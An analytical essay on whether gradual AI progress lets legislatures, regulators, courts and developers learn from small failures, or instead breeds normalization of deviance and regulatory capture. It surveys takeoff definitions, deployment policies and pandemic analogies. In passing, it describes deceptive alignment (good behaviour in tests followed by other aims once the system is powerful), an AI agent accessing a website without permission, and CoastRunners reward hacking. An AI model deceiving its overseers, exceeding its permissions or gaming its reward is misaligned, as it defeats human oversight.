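# Whether gradual AI progress helps institutions learn or leads to normalization and capture

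## What the question asks

Gradual AI progress happens in many steps, each a modest improvement on the previous system. Many people who study the risks of AI expect this to be safer than a sudden leap, because governments, companies and the public would encounter problems while they were still small. Others expect the extra time to weaken oversight. People who agree on every forecast about the technology can still disagree on this question, because it is about how institutions behave when problems arrive a little at a time.

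Suppose AI systems fail in small ways for ten years. A chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, and a pharmacist catches it. A coding program wipes a company's records, and the company restores them from a backup. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself rather than only answering questions) gets into a website without permission and does little damage. Safety researchers call events like these near misses, because they could have caused serious harm but luck or a last safeguard prevented it. A warning shot is a visible failure that falls short of catastrophe but shows that a larger danger is real.

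The same failures could lead this society to either of two outcomes by the end of the ten years. It might have mandatory incident reporting, inspectors who know what to look for, and a practised routine for shutting a system down, and be able to trace each of these to a particular failure. Or it might have engineers who dismiss alerts, readers who have seen so many stories about misbehaving chatbots that they skip the next one, and a regulator that takes most of its advice from the firms it regulates.

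### Small steps and calendar speed

Writers on AI have often used "gradual" and "slow" as synonyms. This causes the most confusion in discussions of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave "slow takeoff" a different meaning, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) presents alongside Bostrom's. In Christiano's sense, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within one year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period starts. Otherwise nearly every takeoff would qualify, because if output doubles in one year, it also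 at least doubles over any four years of growth that include that year. Christiano also expected a doubling over eight years before a doubling over two.

The slow case in Christiano's definition is still fast by ordinary standards. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, but to double in four it must grow about 19% a year. Christiano's definition depends on whether the world passes through a stage in which AI is already transforming the economy before it reaches the most extreme stage. By this definition, almost all growth on record has been slow. AI Impacts examined estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one in the millennia before that, around the beginnings of agriculture. World output is an imperfect measure for AI, though, because a system could become powerful enough to escape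 control before businesses had put it to wide use.

In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, Raemon (2024) complained that policymakers would hear "slow" and assume they had plenty of time. Raemon weakly expected the reverse. If AI improves smoothly, each system helps build the next throughout, and the process may finish sooner than if AI contributes little to its own development until late. Raemon proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

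The size of the steps in AI progress doesn't determine how fast it happens. AI-generated pictures of faces improved incrementally, but took only four years to go from crude grey blurs in 2014 to near-photographs in 2018.

More recent progress has also been fast in calendar time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) reported that the best models' horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time in 2025 at around 135 days and saw no very large jumps that year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, compared two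 models released two and a half months apart, with horizons of roughly five and twelve hours. The second estimate is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), and it is debatable whether a step of that size is still modest. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR was estimating by November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

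The two dimensions affect institutions differently. The number of steps affects how many failures people see before the stakes are highest, while the calendar time between failures limits what anyone can do in response. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law and the industry releases new models every three months, it will see twelve rounds of models released before the law passes, which will give it plenty of evidence. If a long quiet period ended in a leap instead, the same legislature would have had time to act but little evidence to study.

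### The institutions and what oversight means for each

Overseeing AI means finding out what developers are doing and being able to make them change it. Several kinds of institution share this job, using different means.

Legislatures write the rules, set up and fund agencies, and call executives to testify. For a legislature, oversight means understanding an industry well enough to write a law that fits it, and revising the law when it no longer fits. Regulators apply the rules to particular companies. An aviation regulator, for example, certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. An AI regulator might demand test results, inspect a company's security or fine it for hiding an incident. Regulators can do little of this well unless they can check a company's account against another source.

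Courts mostly act after harm has occurred. A judge can award damages, order a company to stop a practice, or overturn a regulator's decision that goes beyond the law, and a lawsuit can force internal documents into the open. But somebody has to bring a case before a court can act.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, also have internal safety bodies. Teams test a model before release, and some developers have board committees above those teams. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Oversight at this level means that the people responsible for safety can delay or stop a release even when others in the company want to ship it. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) stress how awkward it is that developers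 themselves define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them.

The press and the public have no formal power over an AI model, but reporters can find and publish its failures, customers can leave, employees can speak up, and voters can remember or forget. This kind of oversight depends on whether people notice a failure and still care about it a month later.

### Learning, normalization, shifting baselines and capture

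Institutional learning is a lasting change in rules, practice or capacity that follows from evidence of a problem and makes the problem less likely to recur. After a child has a severe reaction to nuts, for example, a school has learned if it starts to label every lunch and train the kitchen staff, and still does both after the head teacher leaves. A stern talk at assembly would not count. The definition includes capacity because an agency can learn without changing its rules, for instance by hiring people who understand the technology it regulates.

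Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. For example, a driver who rolls through the stop sign at an empty crossroads every morning without incident eventually stops feeling that he is breaking a rule.

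The process can occur even when people act in good faith. As Barkett and colleagues summarize Vaughan's findings, the engineers and managers who authorized the *Challenger* launch were competent people who sincerely believed it was safe. Vaughan contrasted this with an older account of corporate wrongdoing, in which managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of breaking a safety rule and knowingly break it. The two accounts call for different remedies, because heavier penalties may deter a manager who makes that calculation but are less likely to deter one who sees no violation.

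A shifting baseline is a change in what people count as normal, so that they compare each new state with the recent past rather than the original state. For example, if traffic on a road grows a little every year, each summer seems much like the last to a family living beside it. Only a visitor who remembers the old lane notices that the garden is now too noisy for conversation. Unlike normalization of deviance, a shifting baseline can occur where there was never a standard to depart from.

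Learning and normalization are harder to tell apart in a young industry. Older industries built their safety norms over decades, often after accidents. AI lacks that experience, and Barkett and colleagues argue that industry practice becomes the baseline by default. A habit that would look deviant in a mature industry can then become the standard without anyone having departed from an earlier one.

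Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Suppose a town sets up a board to license taxis and fills it with the owners of taxi firms because they know the trade. The board keeps licences scarce and fares high. This can happen without bribery, and the owners may honestly believe that scarce licences keep standards up. Capture can also lead to more rules, since established firms may want rules that keep newcomers out.

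### Why the outcomes are hard to tell apart

Outsiders can usually see that a rule has changed but have to guess why. For example, a developer might give independent testers four weeks with each new model before release, then later cut that to one week. The company may have reviewed a dozen releases and found that testers caught everything important in the first few days, or it may have cut the time because a rival had launched first. The revised policy would read the same either way, and the company would probably cite experience in both cases.

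Other signs are ambiguous too. A fall in incident reports could mean fewer incidents or less reporting, and a rise could mean worse systems or better detection. A regulator may issue no fines for three years because the industry is following the rules or because the regulator has grown too comfortable with it. Even a stricter rule proves little by itself, as the taxi board example shows.

Interviews with insiders would not show whether an institution is learning or undergoing normalization, since people affected by normalization believe what they say. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies have the conditions for this kind of drift. Safety researchers have left the companies, the companies have revised their frameworks, and models that pass their tests have misbehaved in use. This evidence fits normalization, but the paper acknowledges that it also fits organizations learning under difficult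 conditions. The full record of a drift toward disaster exists only after the disaster has happened. The paper offers a partial test based on whether companies' revisions to their rules follow new safety findings or competitors' moves.

Some of the evidence stays inside the company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but legislators and journalists still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

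Outsiders also can't easily see how large each step in capability is. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. A developer that retires an old test because every new model passes it may be keeping its methods up to date, or it may be dropping the one result that would have worried people. An outsider would need to see what replaced the test to know which.

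The outcomes can also occur together, in different institutions. Barkett and colleagues examine the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's engineers gave a flight-control program more and more authority over the aircraft and came to rely on a single sensor for its data, and someone judged each change acceptable. At the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, managers left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives, and overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Before the crashes, an observer could have taken this for sensible delegation after decades of mostly successful cooperation. Afterwards, a congressional investigation publicly documented the failures of both the company and the regulator. The company had normalized a danger and the regulator had given up much of its independence, while Congress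 did its part of the oversight. Whether Congress's work amounted to learning depends on which changes followed it and how long they last.

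## The case that gradual progress gives institutions time to learn

People who favour gradual progress expect early AI systems to fail in ways that a society can survive and study before later systems can do great harm. Frontier developers have argued this most forcefully, but two of its most careful defenders are academics who don't sell AI models.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of the idea iterative deployment. The company releases a system, watches how people use and abuse it, and applies what it learns to the next one. In June 2020 it began letting outside developers build on its language models. About two years later, in *Language model safety and misuse*, it reported that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. The misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most.

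OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It says a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. People can also work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI thought most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it preferred to learn from weaker systems and avoid giving the world only "one shot to get it right".

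OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, since an AGI able to accelerate its own development could cause major changes in a short time. If so, institutions would have the least time to learn in the final stages, when the stakes were highest.

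In early 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* tied OpenAI's policy more closely to a view of how AI develops. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a single moment when AI systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It reasoned that if AGI came in a leap, developers could practise for it only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If progress was continuous, in its view, they could learn from each system how to make the next one safe, so deployment would help safety.

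OpenAI's example of the old approach was GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019 and at first withheld because it feared malicious use. Critics called the fear overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who took part in the release discussions and later headed OpenAI's policy research, objected to the company's account. Brundage said the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since the company put the model out in stages and shared lessons at each stage. He also said that none of its caution rested on the belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He was more worried about how the new account would affect later decisions. It seemed to him to set up a burden of proof under which concerns count as alarmist and nobody can hold a model back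 without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), read the episode much as Brundage did. The fears about GPT-2 did not come true, but a staged release let OpenAI find that out while it could still switch the model off. Critics at the time wanted the company to publish the whole model at once, which it could not have undone. Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment under the conditions of 2025, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

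A belief in small steps doesn't settle how a developer should release its models. The developer could release a model widely and repair it afterwards, or start with a small release and expand it as results come in. OpenAI recently took the second, more cautious approach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures before letting staff back in. This is decent evidence for running a system under close watch before wider release, but much weaker evidence for selling a system widely in order to learn from it.

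### Speed limits between invention and use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, even if the underlying methods advance very fast. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, with the necessary changes in organizations, laws and habits). Narayanan uses software as an example in his slides for a World Bank conference. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product, and the early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it.

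Different things slow each stage. Cost, hardware and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas hold back new methods. Companies developing products for risky settings need experience in those settings, which they can only gather carefully. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could handle more realistic roads, producing better data to improve the software further. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Diffusion is often slower still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise factory productivity. To benefit, owners had to redesign whole buildings around the production line and change how they hired, trained and managed people.

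If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that benefits and harms come mainly from use, even a sudden leap in a laboratory would reach the public in stages, with chances to intervene at each one. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a stock-market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, the authorities introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. They also point to self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four companies they compare, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the poor safety records helped cause the commercial failures.

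They also offer social media as a case that went badly. Companies arguably neglected safety in the algorithms that choose what people see, and regulators were slow to act. When a self-driving car hits somebody, the public can usually tell which company to blame, but researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do. Transport also had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades of the car people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's job.

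Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept their thesis but qualified it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the many steps between a new capability and its social effects give people many chances to influence those effects. They added in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort.

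Kapoor and Narayanan made a larger qualification in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They expect slow effects on jobs because AI diffuses slowly, but slow diffusion gives little protection against deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its workflows. Protection against attackers depends instead, they argue, on whether a capability helps defenders more than attackers, and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Building resilience requires funding for work such as better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, or helping hospitals and schools find security flaws in their computer systems.

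By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they granted that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). This position is more demanding than the word "normal" suggests. Change may be slow without any intervention, but institutions still have to use the time, and Kapoor and Narayanan found the US government's record on resilience underwhelming.

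### Disclosure first, binding tests later

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes recent AI policy as a case of learning step by step. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave dangerously by itself, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

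A law written too early might therefore regulate the wrong things. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this problem several times in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He writes that if a company sets a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

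Anthropic proposed starting with disclosure, which would require developers to reveal their safety procedures and tests and to report critical safety incidents. Outsiders would see risks more clearly as they emerged, and once the risks were well understood, legislators could use the evidence to write rules aimed at the worst of them. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for binding rules, mainly because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity.

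Amodei proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter deployment of a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in those areas. He would keep harsher measures in reserve in case AI comes to look more like nuclear material than aircraft.

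This record of institutional learning is only half complete, because the disclosure laws exist but the testing regime was still a proposal when Amodei wrote. In his account, the decisive evidence came from a discovery about what his own company's model could do, not from anything a company had to disclose by law. The order of events also depended partly on politics, not just on method. Amodei says that most policymakers then saw no need for more than a hands-off approach, and that transparency rules and similar measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". A critic could accept his whole chronology and still say that it describes a delay that was justified afterward. Amodei's best reply is his footnote about the Responsible Scaling Policy, since it describes early rules going wrong in a company that had every reason to get them right.

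Amodei worries that the first actions of policymakers are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Three months later, his position had moved again, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention has time to keep up. On this later view, step-by-step progress no longer provides enough time by itself, and developers have to deliberately create more.

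### Five premises

OpenAI, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Amodei disagree about where the time to learn comes from, but they need many of the same things to be true. For the small failures of early systems to protect a society from large failures later, five premises have to hold:

1. Weaker systems fail first, while the damage is still repairable.
2. People outside the failing system see the failures.
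3. The early failures share causes with later, larger ones.
4. Someone can act on the evidence in time.
5. Institutions keep the lesson.

The best reason to expect weak systems to fail first is that organizations rarely give important work to an untested machine. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it may ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with a factory. That expectation would be wrong if a system behaved well because the stakes were low. In one form of this, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims during tests and early use, then acts on other aims once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that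 developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI. If those methods don't work well enough, years of good behaviour in small jobs are weak evidence that a system will behave well in large ones.

Failures tend to come to light in ordinary use because it differs from testing. Epic, a hospital software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so during testing it was using the doctor's own judgment about whether the patient had sepsis. A hospital can count missed cases of sepsis, but failures stay hidden when the harm is diffuse, as with social media, or when the only people who know about it work for the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident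 Database draws on news reports, so it omits incidents that no reporter covers. Disclosure laws are an attempt to fix this weakness.

Early failures are useful as warnings only if later systems go wrong for similar reasons. They often should, since developers build each model largely with the methods that produced the last. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that when it improved a model's results on tests drawn from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. But the resemblance between models weakens as the changes from one to the next get bigger. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release models very often with minor changes, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI called insights from earlier models and training methods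 "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and said it was working in a new paradigm, with models that reason through a chain of thought. Mowshowitz expects the resemblance to break down just as failures become more dangerous, because a jump in ability that defeats the existing safeguards would also increase the harm a failure could do.

Whether anyone can act in time depends partly on how many places there are to intervene. There are several for a product such as a self-driving car, and a regulator that can revoke a licence doesn't need a new law. There are fewer for an attack that uses a model anyone can download. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) concedes that if AI develops too fast for society to adapt in the normal way, typical regulation won't do much, and developers would have to work closely with the executive branches of several governments. Eli Lifland of the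 AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks more slowdown is needed than Amodei does. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

Early release can also reduce the time it is supposed to provide. Mowshowitz thinks one of ChatGPT's main effects was to set off a huge increase in interest and spending on AI. OpenAI and society both learned from the release, but they then had less time to apply what they had learned. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it listed an accelerating race among its reasons to change course.

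Institutions have learned lasting safety lessons before. OpenAI points to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and aviation as industries where competition once drove safety down, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs of their own carelessness. A written rule enforced by inspectors can outlast the people who remember the accident. A lesson is much less secure in a company's own policy. Amodei sees an advantage in voluntary frameworks because companies can adapt them more easily than legislatures can amend laws, but companies can also easily drop a requirement that they had got right. Relying on memory is no safer, since six years after GPT-2, OpenAI and its former head of policy research drew opposite lessons from its release. Governments also have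 trouble acting on lessons. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding for any one failure, independently of the others, all five hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Gradual progress improves the odds by supplying more failures. With ten independent failures, the chance that at least one leads to a lasting lesson is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%. These numbers are invented, but they help show where the disagreement lies. Most of the gain from repetition depends on the ten cases being independent. If the same understaffed agency handles all ten, or the same company decides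 each time whether to report, the tenth failure will probably turn out like the first, and the chance of learning stays much nearer to a third.

### Commercial interest in the argument

OpenAI earns money by deploying models, so believing that deployment aids safety gives it one less reason to hold a product back. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarked that the company's gradualist view fits its commercial strategy well. Anthropic also has interests at stake. Disclosure rules let it keep releasing models while evidence accumulated, and a testing regime that a large developer can easily afford may burden a smaller one more. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

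None of this refutes the argument. Seat belt makers profit from the belief that seat belts save lives, and that belief is true. The five premises concern how machines fail and how agencies respond, and anyone can test most of them against other industries without trusting an AI developer. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a forthcoming book but no model to sell, came to a related conclusion. A company's interest may even favour safety in some cases. OpenAI found early on that basic safety research made its models more useful to customers.

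A developer's financial interest matters more when the developer is the main source of information. Outsiders know about the failures OpenAI reported in July 2026, and the repairs and improvement that followed, largely because the company chose to describe them. The interest also matters for Brundage's burden of proof, because a company that earns money from each release may sincerely find the evidence for stopping slightly too weak every time. Mandatory third-party testing, as Amodei proposes, would leave less of that judgment to the company.

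## The case that gradual progress weakens oversight, and the view that it depends

Extra time protects a society only if its institutions use it. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) listed three advantages that people expect from a slow takeoff: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. She argued that the world's institutions had all three opportunities before and during the spread of COVID-19, and that most institutions failed to use them.

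### Missed chances in the pandemic

Governments learned some useful things from earlier epidemics such as SARS, but didn't carry the lessons over to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Krakovna expected similar trouble with AI, because a fix that works for today's systems may not work for more general ones.

Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years. Western countries had at least a month to prepare while the virus spread in China, but most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. These were cheap precautions against a danger that people widely recognized and could easily picture. Krakovna took this failure as a bad sign for advanced AI, whose risks are less tangible.

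Consensus also came late. In March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Anyone who wanted to respond in time had to act before most others agreed and risked looking hysterical, while those who played down the danger looked prudent. In discussion of the post, Krakovna imagined a future with a general-purpose robot in every home, where some owners would take the risks of AI more seriously and others would point out that their own robot had never tried to take over the world.

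Krakovna later added evidence from the virus's variants. The UK government put off locking down against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas", and Canada and the UK imposed travel bans over Omicron after it had begun spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

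The same virus also produced very different results in different countries. Taiwan, which SARS had hit in 2003, kept its early death rate far below that of most European countries. New Zealand did too, although it had had almost no SARS cases. Direct experience of a smaller disaster seems to help, but a capable government can respond well without it.

### Whether AI would go the same way

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, summarized Krakovna's post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field. He agreed that governments could have handled COVID-19 better, but he doubted that this revealed much about a slow takeoff.

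Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act on the pandemic, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus, but he expected a slow takeoff to leave several years for the important decisions. He also saw a drawback to slow AI progress, which probably wouldn't push governments into the crisis mode that speeds up decisions in a pandemic. Krakovna thought the two months were a better guide to a takeoff lasting months. For a slower one, she looked instead at how governments had prepared before 2020, when they had done little despite many years of warning.

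Shah also replied that COVID-19 had created problems no government had recently faced, such as a worldwide shortage of masks. By contrast, he expected the underlying causes of misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) to stay much the same as systems grew more powerful, even though the effects would get worse. Raemon answered that many of the failures over COVID-19 had been simple and familiar, such as US regulators obstructing new tests and health agencies making misleading statements. Shah conceded that governments had failed even at problems they already understood, but he still expected the causes of misalignment to change little.

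That claim depends on how broadly people describe a failure. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI system trained to maximize its score went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. An engineer could treat this as a fault in one level of one game. Someone else could say it shows that AI systems sometimes don't benefit people, a problem so broad that solving it would mean solving all of AI safety. Shah agreed that a society able to learn only the narrowest kind of lesson should expect disaster. Useful lessons fall between these extremes, and the response to SARS suggests that governments often draw them too narrowly.

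Shah's third reply was that the pandemic mainly tested emergency response, while AI safety relies on prevention. The hope is that developers will notice what goes wrong in weak systems and avoid building it into powerful ones. He would have been pessimistic about a plan to wait for powerful systems to fail and then mobilize governments. Krakovna answered that governments can prevent some pandemics too, for instance by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory security. Shah still thought it unclear whether governments had done badly at this, given what they knew before COVID-19. His reply has some force, but it makes developers, rather than governments, responsible for most of the work, so it is less reassuring to anyone who doubts that developers will police themselves.

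The computer scientist Wei Dai, who was more pessimistic than Krakovna, predicted that AI risk would become politicized and that dangerous AI would easily find human allies who would help block an effective response. Improving institutions would then require large reforms to democratic politics. Dai thought that if political dysfunction, an old and well-known problem, had an easy fix, somebody would have applied it already. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is very hard. She suggested that a slow takeoff might give people a new way to do it, using AI that is powerful but not fully general, though she didn't know how well that would work.

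Politicization could make extra time harmful, because the two sides have longer to harden their positions. But politicization can also keep an issue on the political agenda, because a party that has campaigned on a danger has a reason to raise it again. Dai's argument shows only that more time need not bring more agreement, not that reform becomes impossible.

### Control gets harder as knowledge improves

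Governments had the power to prepare for COVID-19, but most used it poorly. With a new technology, the power to act may itself shrink while people wait for evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Amodei invoked this dilemma.

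Collingridge called the later difficulty entrenchment. Suppose a hospital starts using AI to read its scans. In the first year it can drop the system within a week, because its radiologists are still there. Ten years later those radiologists have retired, medical schools train fewer new ones, and the hospital has planned its budget around fast, cheap scans. If the managers discover a serious fault then, they may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to switch the system off without closing wards.

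Genus and Stirling describe other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Companies or countries may compete so hard to perfect one approach that nobody explores another. Experts tied to a technology can shield it from criticism. Mistakes in large projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialized infrastructure take longer to correct and cost more. Expectations can also entrench a technology. For example, when energy planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, which makes the planners' forecast appear to have been right.

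Collingridge's remedy was to make decisions in small steps that people could easily reverse, with alternatives still available and the affected groups able to object. Gradual AI progress can lack all of these conditions, so his remedy doesn't necessarily support it. Even if each model improves only modestly on the last, companies may dismiss the staff who used to do its work, and developers may commit vast sums to data centres. A developer can withdraw a model in a day, but it takes much longer to rebuild the skills and organizations that the model replaced.

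Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome, as *Position Paper: If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) points out. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the law professor Edward Parson tested the dilemma against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He found that the tension between knowledge and control was real and widespread, but that industrial democracies had still brought many risks under control.

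Car pollution is one of Parson's examples. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. People who campaign for controls in such cases often lose at first, but Parson thinks they have the advantage in the long run. As an industry grows, its defenders find it harder to call the damage trivial, and as engineers improve the remedies, it gets harder to call the remedies unaffordable. This is good evidence against the idea that delay always weakens control. But Parson counts late control as a success only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible in the meantime.

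Nuclear power and aviation succeeded for a different reason. Knowledge of the risks was weak because the worst accidents are rare and hard to predict, but control was strong. The risk was concentrated in relatively few facilities or standardized designs, technically competent organizations ran them, and people feared disasters so much that hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Parson found regulation harder when the harm worked through a newly discovered mechanism or depended on how people used the technology, or when one name covered a loose collection of methods. He listed AI as an example of the last problem.

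AI today has some of the conditions that favor oversight and some that work against it. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, which makes training somewhat like nuclear power. But people across whole populations use AI, and they disagree about how dangerous it is. Regulators may therefore find it easier to set rules for training than to undo a harmful habit among millions of users.

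Parson recommends acting earlier on weaker knowledge, with rules that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn. That flexibility is Parson's answer to Amodei's worry that early rules would target the wrong things. The drawback is that authority shifts from elected bodies to technical agencies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also favours early action. Drawing on the history of the internet, it argues that early design and security choices shape the problems regulators face later, and that the opportunity to set up effective AI governance may not last indefinitely.

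### When institutions need people less

A government might still be able to regulate AI but lose its motive to do so. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without machines dramatically seizing power. Their core argument, which Kulveit summarizes in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), is that economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because people are extremely useful to them. If AI can replace human thinking, that reason weakens, and Kulveit expects all three to serve people less.

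A government funded mainly by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. If most of its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits, it loses much less by neglecting them. Workers also gain little from striking if their employer can easily replace them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which could make it harder for people to organize. A state could therefore become less responsive to its citizens without anyone lobbying it, unlike in regulatory capture, where an industry influences its regulator.

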